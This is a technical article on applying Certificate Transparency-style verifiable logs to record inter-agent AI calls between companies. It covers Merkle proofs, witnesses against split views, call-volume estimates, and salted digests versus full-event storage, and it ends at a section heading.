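# Scaling verifiable logs to the volume of AI agent actions

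## Verifiable logs and the records AI agents would put in them

A verifiable log is an append-only list of records whose operator cannot change or remove an entry without getting caught. The operator builds a tree of cryptographic hashes over the entries and signs a short summary of the tree as it grows. Anyone who kept an old summary can check it against a new one to see whether earlier entries have been changed or removed. The best-known verifiable logs hold the certificates that identify websites to browsers, and Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists others for Go software modules and phone firmware. In 2026 several authors proposed using the same structure to record the actions of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan a step, carry it out with software tools, take in the result and repeat.

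Much of what agents do stays inside one company, but some of it involves inter-agent calls, in which one company's agent sends a request to an agent or tool that another company runs and gets a response. Records of these calls are harder to keep. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price on 200 pump valves. The supplier's agent quotes $9,400, the purchasing agent accepts, and three weeks later an invoice arrives for $10,400. The manufacturer's records have the lower figure and the supplier's have the higher one. Each company's staff can edit its own database, so neither company can show a court that its records are what its software wrote at the time.

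Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe the same position from the provider's side. The customer can hand over a runtime log, but the customer controls that log, so the provider still has to take the customer's word. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this a "broken attribution chain", because each organisation keeps its own records and nobody can join them up. This matters even when nobody lies. In one of their examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and agrees to a price above the new limit. Resolving a dispute over that purchase depends on knowing the order of events. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026),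 in *From Conversations to Commitments*, raise a similar case. One log holds a compliance check on an early offer, another holds the acceptance of a revised offer, and nothing shows whether the check covered the terms that the buyer accepted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) requires any remedy to let a neutral third party verify the record without trusting either operator.

Signing every record solves part of the problem. A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds the signing key, and verification fails if anyone alters a byte. But the supplier holds its own key, so it can sign a fresh $10,400 quote, put last month's date on it and delete the $9,400 one. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) points out that each record in such an archive verifies on its own, but the collection doesn't prove that no records were deleted, reordered or backdated. If the supplier's agent had sent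 a signed quote, the manufacturer would have good evidence of that one message, though not that it was the last. The two companies lack a mechanism that fixed the whole sequence of records before anyone had a reason to change it.

### An eight-entry log, worked by hand

The building block is a hash function. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns an input of any length into a 32-byte digest, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same digest. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the specification that engineers know as RFC 6962, build a log out of SHA-256 with two rules, where ‖ means joining bytes end to end:

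```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

The prefix bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, an attacker could join two neighbouring hashes and present the resulting 64 bytes as an entry, since those bytes would hash to a value already in the tree.

Take eight entries, d0 to d7, and let d5 be the supplier's quote. Each entry gives a leaf hash, h0 to h7. Neighbouring hashes pair up until one is left, which is the root:

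```
                     root
               /              \
          n0123                n4567
         /     \              /     \
      n01       n23        n45       n67
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
    |    |    |    |     |    |    |    |
    d0   d1   d2   d3    d4   d5   d6   d7
```

The tree head, which some specifications call a checkpoint, consists of the log's size (eight) and its root hash, signed by whoever runs the log. It stays tiny however long the log gets. In an example in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for signatures on tree heads, the tree head for a log of 20,852,163 entries contains only a name, that number, one root hash and the signatures.

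Now the manufacturer wants to know whether its quote is really under the root. It has d5 and the tree head. The missing pieces are h4, n67 and n0123, and those three hashes are the inclusion proof. The manufacturer computes:

```
h5    = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d5)
n45   = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
n4567 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ n45 ‖ n67)
root  = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ n0123 ‖ n4567)
```

If the last line matches the root in the tree head, d5 is in the log at that position. If the supplier had logged $10,400 instead, h5 and every hash above it would be different. The proof is 96 bytes long and reveals none of the other seven entries.

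A consistency proof answers a different worry, that the log operator rewrote something between two tree heads. Say the manufacturer saved a tree head when the log had six entries. When the size is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below it, so six entries split into four and two, and the old root was SHA-256(0x01 ‖ n0123 ‖ n45). For the step from six entries to eight the proof is n45, n67 and n0123. The manufacturer uses it twice:

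```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ n0123 ‖ n45)
new root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ n0123 ‖ SHA-256(0x01 ‖ n45 ‖ n67))
```

Both results must match the signed roots. If someone had edited d5 in the meantime, n45 would have changed, and no hashes would satisfy both lines unless someone broke SHA-256.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree, which adds one hash to a proof. For n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes an RFC 6962 tree built for the actions of agents on a personal computer, and reports measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. This matches the 14 hashes the formula gives, at 32 bytes each. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and a log that took in 200 billion entries a day for a year would need 47, or about 1.5 kilobytes.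 Volume therefore has little effect on the size of a single proof, but it does affect how much somebody has to store and read. Logs already in use on the web are a useful guide to that load.

### Certificate Transparency and the people who read logs

When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a given key belongs to the bank's domain. An authority that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has broken into, can issue a certificate for that domain to someone else, and the bank may never find out. To address this, Certificate Transparency has authorities submit certificates to public logs, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks a log's signed acknowledgement. The bank can then find a bad certificate in the logs, although the logs do not prevent it from being issued. According to Zhang, Certificate Transparency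 covers billions of certificates, which makes it the obvious precedent for logging agent calls in bulk.

A log operator is the party that runs a log ("operator" alone means a party that runs an agent or a service that agents call). A monitor reads the log and looks for entries that should not be there. As Laurie, Langley and Kasper describe it, a monitor fetches the latest tree head, checks the signature, downloads all the entries, rebuilds the tree and compares roots, then does the same for the new entries whenever the tree head changes. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a log operator cannot prove that a search returned every matching entry, so a monitor checking a single domain still has to read the entries for all of them. The same page also discusses who can judge an entry once a monitor has found it. For a certificate, only the domain's owner knows whether the request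 was genuine. The two companies would have to judge the valve quote, and they disagree about it.

A more important difference is that certificates are public documents, while agent calls can contain quotes, patient queries and contract terms that few companies would publish to a log strangers can read. The log structure is still usable if each entry is a digest, which commits to a record without containing it. But a monitor reading the log then sees only 32 random-looking bytes per entry unless someone provides the underlying record.

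### Split views, and why a log needs witnesses

Everything so far assumes that all readers see the same tree. Suppose the supplier runs its own log and creates a split view, in which different readers see different trees. It builds two trees that agree up to d4, but d5 is the $9,400 quote in one and a $10,400 quote in the other. The supplier signs both roots with the same key, then sends the manufacturer the head of the tree with the lower price and the auditor the head of the other. Both readers' inclusion proofs check out, as do their consistency proofs as the log grows, because each tree is consistent with itself.

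The log operator's signature shows that the key holder signed this root, but not whether the key holder also signed another. Laurie, Langley and Kasper treat two conflicting tree heads from one log as cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. Someone has to hold both, though, and the manufacturer and the auditor may never compare the tree heads they received. The 2013 specification left that exchange to a future document, and its successor, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, still leaves it out of scope. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede in the successor that a log showing different clients different views can get around their checks, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

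That may be tolerable on the web, where different parties issue certificates and operate logs. It is a much bigger concession for agents, because the log operator may well be a party to the dispute. Zhang's system has this gap. A user with full control of the machine could stop the logging process, edit the storage and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang excludes this attacker from the threat model and says that a defence would need, among other things, outside comparison of roots. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda calls a log without protection from split views "just a complicated signature algorithm".

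Valsorda's design addresses this problem with a witness, a party independent of the log that stores the last tree head it saw. When the log operator produces a new tree head, it sends it to the witness with a consistency proof. If the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one, the witness adds its own signature, called a cosignature. The witness never reads the entries and stores little more than one tree head per log, which is why volunteers can run witnesses.

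In the valve case, a witness that had cosigned the tree with the $9,400 quote would refuse to cosign the tree with $10,400, so an auditor who insists on that witness's cosignature would never accept the second version. A participant on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, noted that a cosignature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, not that none exists. A careful reader therefore asks for cosignatures from several witnesses under separate control. Mih argues that a witness operated by the log's producer is a replica and adds no assurance.

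Even a perfectly witnessed log can contain entries that are untrue, such as a false quote that the supplier logs on time. It also cannot show an action that nobody submitted.

### Logging both sides of a call

Those limits are a reason to have both companies keep a log. In cross-witnessed logging, each side of a call records it in a log, and parties independent of that side cosign the log's tree heads. A draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, uses the related term "cross-witnessing pattern" for linking logs that each agent platform runs for itself, but leaves the definitions of the witness and monitor roles to its next version.

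If the manufacturer and the supplier had worked this way, the manufacturer's log would hold a digest of the quote it received, and the supplier's log would hold a digest of the quote it sent. Matching digests would settle what the message contained. If the digests differed, that would remain unsettled, but each company would be held to the version it logged at the time, before the invoice and the dispute. If only one side logged the call, the entry would be only that side's claim. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) does not treat a log entry as proof that the other party received anything, and requires a receipt signed by the receiver.

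Logging takes time as well as storage, because an entry is protected only once a published tree head covers it. The wait between submission and that point is the integration delay. If the log uses witnesses, a sceptical counterparty should not rely on the tree head until they have cosigned it. Until then, in Mih's analysis, an entry is exactly as strong as one in an unwitnessed log. Certificate logs avoid the wait by returning a signed promise to include the entry within a fixed period, which lets the website carry on. An agent about to commit $9,400 could proceed on a similar promise and accept a gap in its evidence, or it could hold the order until the cosigned tree head arrives.

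Mih doubts that companies would send every record to an outside service, arguing that a producer with thousands of records a day will not accept the cost or the latency. AI agents could produce far more records than that. With two entries per call, 5 million calls a day would produce 10 million entries, 1 billion calls would produce 2 billion, and 100 billion calls would produce 200 billion. What would it cost to give every inter-agent call a cross-witnessed record at those volumes, and how much would it delay each call?

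## Estimating how many calls there are to log

Nobody seems to publish a count of calls between agents of different operators. Companies publish related figures, such as traffic at one service, growth rates with no starting number, or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that little public data exists on where agents run, and counts the tools available to them. By February 2026, developers had published 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call outside software. Downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, but they don't measure calls, since a downloaded tool may handle a million calls or none.

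### What the published figures count

The most useful figure comes from Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira. It reports that the MCP server it hosts receives more than five million tool calls every working day and has over a million users a month. Nearly a third of the calls write data. Many of the agents making the calls, such as Claude and Cursor, belong to other companies, so the figure is close to a true count of inter-agent calls. But it covers only one service, and Atlassian says the number of calls is growing every month.

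In the *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) of Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, chief executive Marc Benioff reported nearly a trillion API calls (requests from one program to another) in a single quarter, or about 11 billion a day. This is an upper comparison for agent calls because the total includes calls from ordinary software as well as agents, and Benioff did not separate them. It is best read as the traffic that one large company's systems already handle from programs of every kind. MCP calls since the April launch had reached 4.5 million by late May, or roughly one for every 220,000 API calls in the quarter.

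Later Salesforce figures don't show how much of this traffic comes from agents. Salesforce's *Q2 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) reports a sixfold rise in MCP and command-line calls but gives no total. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports 7.2 billion tasks for the company's AI agents and features in the latest quarter, or about 78 million a day, but a task may involve ten calls to other companies or none.

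The best evidence on growth comes from ChatGPT. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, and more than doubled in August alone. On average, they slightly less than doubled each month over those seven months. At that pace, Atlassian's traffic would pass a billion calls a day in about eight months, but it will probably grow more slowly, because OpenAI was widening access to connected tools between January and August and ChatGPT's starting level may have been very low. OpenAI's 98-fold figure comes without a January call count, so it can't be converted into a number of calls.

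OpenRouter, a gateway that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, has the closest thing to market-wide data. Fireworks AI's *50 Trillion Tokens Per Day* cites OpenRouter's November 2025 rankings for a figure of 42.2 million tool calls a week by coding agents, or about six million a day. That figure is a year old and excludes every other kind of agent.

OpenRouter's figures allow a newer estimate. For the week beginning November 2, 2026, OpenRouter charts about 4.4 billion requests in its 10K context band alone. Its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said in SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* that 46% of completions for one leading model family ended in a tool call. Applying that share to the 4.4 billion requests gives about 290 million tool calls a day. Clark also put OpenRouter at roughly 1% of global inference, so multiplying by a hundred gives something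 like 29 billion tool calls a day worldwide.

That estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. Many of the requests in the 10K band go to small, cheap models that may call tools less often than the family Clark described, but the band also leaves out longer requests, where a lot of agent work happens. Clark's 1% is a share of tokens, and OpenRouter's traffic has grown several-fold since then. The share of requests that end in a tool call also changes quickly. SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents* reports that it rose from under 5% to over 25% in twelve months for Anthropic's models on the same gateway.

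Most of those calls probably stay within one operator's systems. A coding agent mainly compiles code, runs tests and searches a repository, often on the developer's own machine, and UK AISI found that tools for software and IT made up 90% of downloads. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* describes a gateway that connects Uber's agents to more than 10,000 of the company's own services. Uber's agents also use outside tools, but the weekly task count doesn't show how often. A company with such a gateway can plan by counting the calls that go out through it instead of using the estimates above.

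The share of calls that cross company boundaries may rise. UK AISI counted 46 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later, and a payment nearly always involves someone else's system.

### Why token totals don't give a number of calls

Token totals are much easier to find than call counts. *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026) reports that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or about 103 trillion a day. Converting that total to calls requires assuming a number of tokens per call, and the published figures imply very different values.

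*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter processed more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. Dividing seven trillion tokens a week by the 42.2 million weekly tool calls from about the same time gives roughly 166,000 tokens per call. Salesforce said in May 2026 that it had converted 28.6 trillion tokens into 3.8 billion "agentic work units", its own measure of what its agents get done, which is about 7,500 tokens per unit.

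Google's tokens would correspond to 620 million calls a day with the OpenRouter ratio and 14 billion with the Salesforce ratio. Neither ratio measures tokens per call, because the OpenRouter ratio divides everyone's tokens by the calls of coding agents alone, and a Salesforce work unit isn't a call. Google's total also includes a lot of text that didn't involve an agent. OpenRouter itself warns that token volume is not a count of requests. Token totals are still useful for indicating how quickly an estimate becomes outdated. OpenRouter's volume rose 37% in October 2026 alone.

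### From calls per day to entries per second

A day has 86,400 seconds, and each inter-agent call produces two entries, one in each side's log. The conversion is:

```
entries per second = calls per day ÷ 86,400 × 2 × peak factor
```

For Atlassian's five million calls, the division gives 58 calls a second, and doubling gives 116 entries a second on average.

The peak factor accounts for uneven traffic. Atlassian counts its calls per working day. If all of them fell within eight hours, the rate during those hours would be three times the 24-hour average, so three is a sensible peak factor for planning. Customers in different time zones and agents that work through the night would lower the peak. But if thousands of companies scheduled their agents to start on the hour, the rate could go well above three times the average for a few seconds. A log that queues submissions can handle a short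 burst like that, but with a longer integration delay.

Three reference loads cover the range that the published figures suggest:

| Load | Calls a day | Calls a second | Entries a second, average | Entries a second, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 million | 58 | 116 | 347 |
| Medium | 1 billion | 11,574 | 23,148 | 69,444 |
| Large | 100 billion | 1.16 million | 2.31 million | 6.94 million |

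The small load is one service's actual traffic today. The medium load is a guess at all inter-agent calls now or fairly soon. If the world makes 29 billion tool calls a day, the medium load assumes that about one in 29 of them crosses a company boundary. The large load is about nine times Salesforce's entire API traffic and more than three times the rough world total for tool calls of every kind. There is no published evidence that inter-agent calls are close to the large load, but it is worth planning for because one product's calls grew 98-fold in seven months.

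### What multiplies the entries

The estimate of two entries per call assumes that each side writes one entry covering both the request and the response, which can't be completed until the response exists. If the supplier's agent crashes after receiving an order, or the connection drops, an important message may have no entry. Each side can close that gap by logging the request when it sends or receives it and logging the response separately, which doubles the count to four entries per call.

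Retries add to the number of calls. Clark demonstrated the problem by sending 213 tool calls to a model on one provider and getting an error. The errors went away after a switch to another provider serving the same model. Some failures of this kind never reach another company, because the agent's own software rejects a malformed call before sending it. But if a call times out, the other side may have received it and acted on it, so each attempt needs its own record. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − p). A 10% failure rate adds 11% to the load, and a 50% rate doubles it.

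Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its job, can increase the number of calls much more. Yang describes one instruction leading to several sub-agents, each making its own model calls and tool calls. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* says a single task can lead to dozens of model calls. Many of those calls stay inside one company, but an ordinary request can reach several companies. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a user who asks ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting may set off calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

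Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent asks five suppliers for a price on the pump valves, and each supplier's agent asks a carrier what delivery would cost. The buyer's one question leads to ten calls between agents, or 20 log entries. Logging requests and responses separately doubles that to 40, and a 10% failure rate raises the average to about 44.

This fan-out multiplier should be applied to counts of tasks or user requests, not to counts of calls. Atlassian's five million already includes the calls that sub-agents made to its server, so multiplying it for sub-agents would count those calls twice. Salesforce's 78 million tasks a day would come to 780 million calls, not far below the medium load, if each task made ten calls to other operators, but nobody outside the company can tell whether ten is close to the real number.

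If the published counts leave out failed attempts, the adjustments for logging requests and responses separately and for retries both apply to all three reference loads. With a 10% failure rate, they raise the small load's peak from 347 to about 770 entries a second, the medium load's to about 154,000, and the large load's to about 15.4 million.

### Against the volume of certificates

Certificate Transparency logs handle a comparable stream every day, so they provide a check on these numbers. *Certificate Transparency - Part 1 - TesseraCT*, by IPng Networks, cites an estimate from log operators of about 17 million new certificates a day worldwide, or 200 to 250 a second. Each certificate needs an entry in two or three logs, depending on how long it is valid, and IPng Networks puts the upper bound on the average at about 2.2 entries per certificate. That makes 430 to 550 entries a second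 across all the logs.

The small load, at 116 entries a second, is about a quarter of the web's certificate volume, and its simple peak of 347 is also below it. Logging every call to Atlassian's server on both sides would therefore create fewer entries than the web's certificates do. The medium load is roughly 40 to 50 times the certificate volume, and the large load is more than 4,000 times that volume.

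These totals cover everyone, and no single log would have to take all the entries. Many independent operators run certificate logs, and agent calls would be spread over far more companies than that. If 10,000 companies shared the medium load evenly, each would log 2.3 entries a second. Real traffic would be much less even, because a popular service is one side of every call it receives. Atlassian's half of the small load is 58 entries a second. If every API call that Salesforce receives came from another company's agent, its half of the entries would be about 130,000 a second, before allowing for peaks.

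## Choosing what an entry holds: the full event or a digest

The medium load is 2 billion entries a day whatever the entries contain, but one entry can be several hundred times the size of another. The supplier in the pump valve dispute could log the whole exchange, including the request, the quote and the delivery terms. It could log a 32-byte digest of the exchange and keep the text in its own database. Or it could log a small record with a few readable fields, such as the time and the name of the tool, and a hash in place of the text. The payload is the content that was hashed.

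### What a reader can check in each case

If the log holds full events, an auditor needs almost nothing else. The auditor can read the $9,400 quote, check it against the supplier's pricing rules and look up every other quote the agent gave that week. Certificate logs also hold full entries. Sunlight, one design for such logs, serves whole certificates in its data files and saves space by listing each issuing authority's certificate once, in a shared file.

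*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for logging an agent's full events. The format has separate entry types for messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and the model's reasoning, and an optional ID links each result to its call. An auditor could use such a record to compare the reasoning with what the agent then did. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype logger, leaves the reasoning out, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. Logging messages and tool results is also risky because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, they may contain personal data.

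Log software also limits the size of a full event. Debian's *state.go*, code for reading logs stored as static files, reads each entry's length as a 16-bit number, so an entry can't exceed 65,535 bytes. A tool result with a long contract attached could easily be bigger, and then the log would have to hold a hash of it instead.

The small record in *Agent Flight Recorder* contains an event ID, a sequence number, the tool's name, a timestamp, the recorder's identity, a hash of the payload and the digest of the previous record. An auditor can use these to see that the supplier's agent used its quoting tool at 14:02, and which tools it used before and after. The auditor can't see the price until somebody hands over the payload, and can then use the hash to check whether that payload is the original. The IETF's *COSE Hash Envelope* (2025), a draft format for signing a hash in place of a payload,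 has fields for the hash algorithm, the payload's content type and its location. These fields are worth the extra bytes because somebody may have to find the payload and recompute its hash years later.

An auditor who has only digests can count them and see their order. To check the quote, the auditor needs the exact payload, the entry's position and an inclusion proof. The supplier should save the position with the payload, or someone will have to scan the log for a matching digest. If several companies share a log, each entry also has to identify who submitted it. Sigsum does this by storing a signature and a hash of the signer's public key with each checksum, for a total of 128 bytes.

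### Storage per day

The storage for one day is the number of entries multiplied by the size of each:

| Entry | Size | Small load | Medium load | Large load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare digest | 32 bytes | 320 MB | 64 GB | 6.4 TB |
| Small record | 512 bytes | 5.1 GB | 1.02 TB | 102 TB |
| Full event | 10 kB | 100 GB | 20 TB | 2,000 TB |

The 512-byte figure is the amount *Agent Flight Recorder* stores per event. The 10 kB figure is an assumption, and would cover about 1,700 words of plain English across the request and response. Real calls will vary a lot, and one that returns a long document could be many times bigger. The tree's own hashes add a little over 32 bytes to every entry, which roughly doubles the size in the first row but hardly changes the last.

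To prove anything with the digests, the companies would still have to keep the 20 TB of payloads they produce between them each day at the medium load. But they can keep the payloads in ordinary private storage and delete them on a schedule. Birkholz and colleagues cite the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems and recommend keeping records for at least 12 months. If the companies deleted payloads after 12 months, the total at the medium load would level off at about 7.3 petabytes as long as traffic stayed steady, while a log of full events would keep growing for as long as it ran.

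Small entries also help readers. A monitor that reads everything at the medium load would need a constant 1.9 gigabits a second for full events and about 6 megabits a second for digests. Certificate log operators already have this problem at a much lower volume. *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, a proposal on a mailing list, estimates that a large portion of read traffic comes from clients that don't need whole certificates, and calls serving them full entries "a colossal waste of bandwidth". It proposes a second, trimmed copy of each entry with its position, its timestamp and the names in the certificate.

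### What deployed logs store

Outside web certificates, two established logs keep digests. One is Rekor, the software-signature log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Rekor used to store attestations, which are signed statements about a piece of software, such as how it was built. The README for Sigstore's *Rekor* (2026) gives a limit of 100 KB per attestation on the public log. A change to Sigstore's signing tool, *switch to uploading DSSE types to rekor instead of intoto* (bobcallaway, 2023), meant that Rekor would no longer keep the attestations the tool submitted. The log instead returned digests that people could compare with their own copies.

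Version 2 of Rekor, which Sigstore released in October 2025, has no attestation storage. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells users to keep attestations next to the software they describe. The release also removed nine entry types and kept two, one for software files and one for attestations. Sigstore has since moved attestations to the entry type for files, which holds a hash, so clients no longer send the full signed statement to the log. The public service still uses version 1 by default, mainly because version 2 would break existing client software.

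Sigsum has never stored content, because its designers worried about log poisoning, in which a stranger submits illegal or abusive material to a log that can't remove it. Submitters also can't choose the checksum that gets logged. A signer submits the hash of a document, and the log hashes that again before adding it to the tree. Anyone who wanted to spell out a message in the entries would have to try huge numbers of inputs to get the right bytes. The log operator never sees the document, so it can't mine it for information.

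Both precedents apply only partly to agent calls. A software package has many copies, and people who verify its signature already have the package, so the payload behind the digest is easy to find. The supplier's quote may be held only by the two companies, and one of them would benefit if it were lost.

### How digests go wrong

A digest hides its payload only if nobody can guess the payload. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks whether the supplier has 200 valves in stock, and the supplier answers "yes" or "no" and logs a digest of the answer. A competitor reading the log can hash both words and see which digest matches. Longer messages are often no safer. If the competitor knows the layout of a quote and everything in it except the price, and the price is at most $20,000, they have only about two million prices to try, counting in cents. A laptop can hash that many short messages in about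 a second.

The remedy is a salt, a random value that the supplier puts in front of the answer before hashing it:

```
without a salt:  SHA-256("no")           2 possible digests
with a salt:     SHA-256(salt ‖ "no")    2^129 possible inputs
```

The second line assumes a salt of 128 bits, or 16 bytes. The competitor would have to try every salt with both answers, which no computer can do. The supplier stores the salt with the message and reveals both in a dispute. The supplier can't use the salt to change its answer later, because it would need a second salt that made "yes" produce the digest it had logged for "no", and nobody knows how to find one. Each message needs a new salt, because if the supplier reused one, equal answers would have equal digests, and revealing the salt for one message would let people guess the answers in all the others that used it.

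If the two companies each pick their own salt, their digests differ even when the messages are identical, which makes their logs harder to compare. The sender can avoid this by including the salt in the message, so that both sides hash the same bytes. But then anyone who can read both logs will see the matching digests and learn that the companies dealt with each other. Companies that want to hide this can use separate salts and compare digests only in a dispute, by revealing their salts and payloads to an arbitrator.

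Encoding is a duller problem and probably a more common one. Here are two ways to write the same quote in JSON, the text format that most agent protocols use:

```
{"qty":200,"price":9400}
{"price":9400.0,"qty":200}
```

A program reading either one would get the same quantity and price, but the bytes differ, so the digests are completely different. If the manufacturer's software parsed the quote and wrote it out again before hashing it, the two logs would contain different digests for a message that nobody had changed. An arbitrator could resolve this by comparing the payloads, if both sides still had them. With only the digests, the arbitrator couldn't distinguish this mismatch from the $1,000 discrepancy.

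*Agent Flight Recorder* uses a canonical encoding, so the same data always produces the same bytes. The encoding is the deterministic form of CBOR (a binary counterpart of JSON), which has fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. The two companies would still have to agree on a few details that those rules leave open, such as whether a price is a whole number or a decimal, and which of two Unicode forms to use for an accented letter. A simpler option is for both companies to hash and save the exact bytes sent over the network, which works well if no gateway between them rewrites the message.

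The worst failure is losing the payload, because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges, the log still proves that a record existed but nobody can recover what was in it. A company can also delete a payload on purpose. If the supplier claims that a disk failure destroyed the $9,400 quote, nobody can disprove the claim from the digest alone. But if the manufacturer kept its own copy of the quote and the salt, it can prove what the supplier logged, because hashing them will reproduce the supplier's digest. This is a strong reason to put the salt in the message, since the manufacturer couldn't use its copy to check the supplier's log if only the supplier knew the salt.

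Both companies should therefore keep the payload, the salt, the inclusion proof and the tree head that the proof is checked against. A third copy held by a neutral party would help if both companies might have reason to discard theirs. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this to an agreement between the operator and its counterparties or regulator.

### Showing one call to an auditor, and deleting one

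The manufacturer may want to show an auditor three calls out of a thousand without opening the other 997. If it has encrypted all the payloads with one key, it has to decrypt the three itself or give away everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key instead. It groups events into batches, which it calls epochs, and derives the keys in two steps with HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys:

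```
epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch ID)
event key = HKDF(epoch key, event ID)
```

HKDF is one-way, so the holder of an event key can't work out the epoch key or any other event's key. The manufacturer sends the auditor three event keys. The auditor decrypts the three payloads, hashes each one, compares the hashes with those in the logged records, and checks the inclusion proofs. The operator needs to store only the master secret, because it can derive the other keys again when needed.

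The scheme depends on the manufacturer choosing what to hand over. But a court could order it to disclose the epoch key, and anyone with that key could derive every event key in the epoch. One disclosed key would expose 100 payloads if the epoch held 100 events, or five million if it covered a whole day at a service as busy as Atlassian's. Short epochs limit the damage, though a court that can demand an epoch key can presumably demand the master secret too.

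Encrypting the payload doesn't remove the need for a salt either. The logged record contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, so a competitor could guess "yes" or "no" and check the guess against the hash without decrypting anything. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) encrypts the hashes themselves, in a 467-byte entry that only the agent's owner can read. An owner who loses the key can never read the entry again.

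Deletion is harder, because the log is append-only by design. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for log designers, warns that nobody can remove an entry without destroying the log, but a footnote adds that the log operator can replace a full entry with its hash and leave the rest of the tree valid. Any monitor that retrieves the entries will notice the replacement. Monitors that downloaded the original will still have it, so the replacement is little help if the entry held a patient's query.

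With payloads outside the log, a company can delete its copies in the ordinary way. If backups make that impractical, it can destroy the keys and leave the encrypted data unreadable. Destroying only an event key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from the epoch key. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore requires the operator to destroy or replace the epoch key. The master secret can also regenerate the epoch key, so an operator that wants to delete one epoch and keep the rest has to choose its epoch keys at random and store them separately.

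Destroying an epoch key makes every payload in that epoch unreadable, so to delete one payload out of 100, the operator first has to re-encrypt the other 99. Using a separate random key for every event avoids this but adds 32 bytes per event. At the medium load, the keys take up another 64 GB a day, as much as the bare digests, which seems reasonable for a company that expects many deletion requests.

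Deleting the payload leaves its hash in the log. If the payload is guessable and was hashed without a salt, anyone could still confirm a guess. If a salt was used, the operator has to destroy it too. The other company's copy survives unless that company also agrees to delete it. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, whether the result satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining metadata can be linked to.

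### What still leaks

Salted digests hide what the messages contain, but not how many there are. If the supplier runs a public log, each tree head gives the log's size, and a competitor can see how the supplier's business changes from hour to hour. The supplier could hide the pattern by adding dummy entries, since a salted digest looks like any other 32 random bytes. Each dummy should be a salted digest of the word "dummy", so that the supplier can prove afterwards which entries were fake. If the dummies were actual random bytes, the supplier could later pass off an inconvenient entry as one of them. Dummies add to the load, so this suits quiet logs better than busy ones.

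Small records leak more than their size suggests. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves the tool name, the time and the recorder's identity readable, and a run of calls to a tool called "issue_refund" can reveal a lot about a company's activity that week. Birkholz and colleagues allow a signer to detach the payload and send it separately, but the session ID, the agent's vendor and the start time stay in a readable header. The signature doesn't cover that header, so someone could alter those fields without invalidating the signature. To make such changes detectable, an entry should hash the whole signed package.

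Figuera's encrypted entries still show which service signed them and a hash of the agent's access token. Anyone who has the token can find all the entries made under it, and strangers could do the same if they guessed it, so Figuera requires tokens with at least 128 bits of randomness. In Rekor, the entry for a signed code change includes the signer's certificate, as Debian's *verification.md* describes, and these certificates often contain an email address. That suits open-source software, where people want to know who signed a release. If a purchasing agent's log had the same field, competitors could see who was buying and when.

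Reading the log can also reveal which entry the reader is interested in. Google points out that if a tree head covers only one new entry, anyone who asks for a proof to that tree head is probably interested in that entry. If 10,000 companies shared the medium load evenly and each log published a tree head every second, each tree head would cover only two or three new entries, and overnight it might cover one.

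## Choosing which calls to log: all of them or a sample

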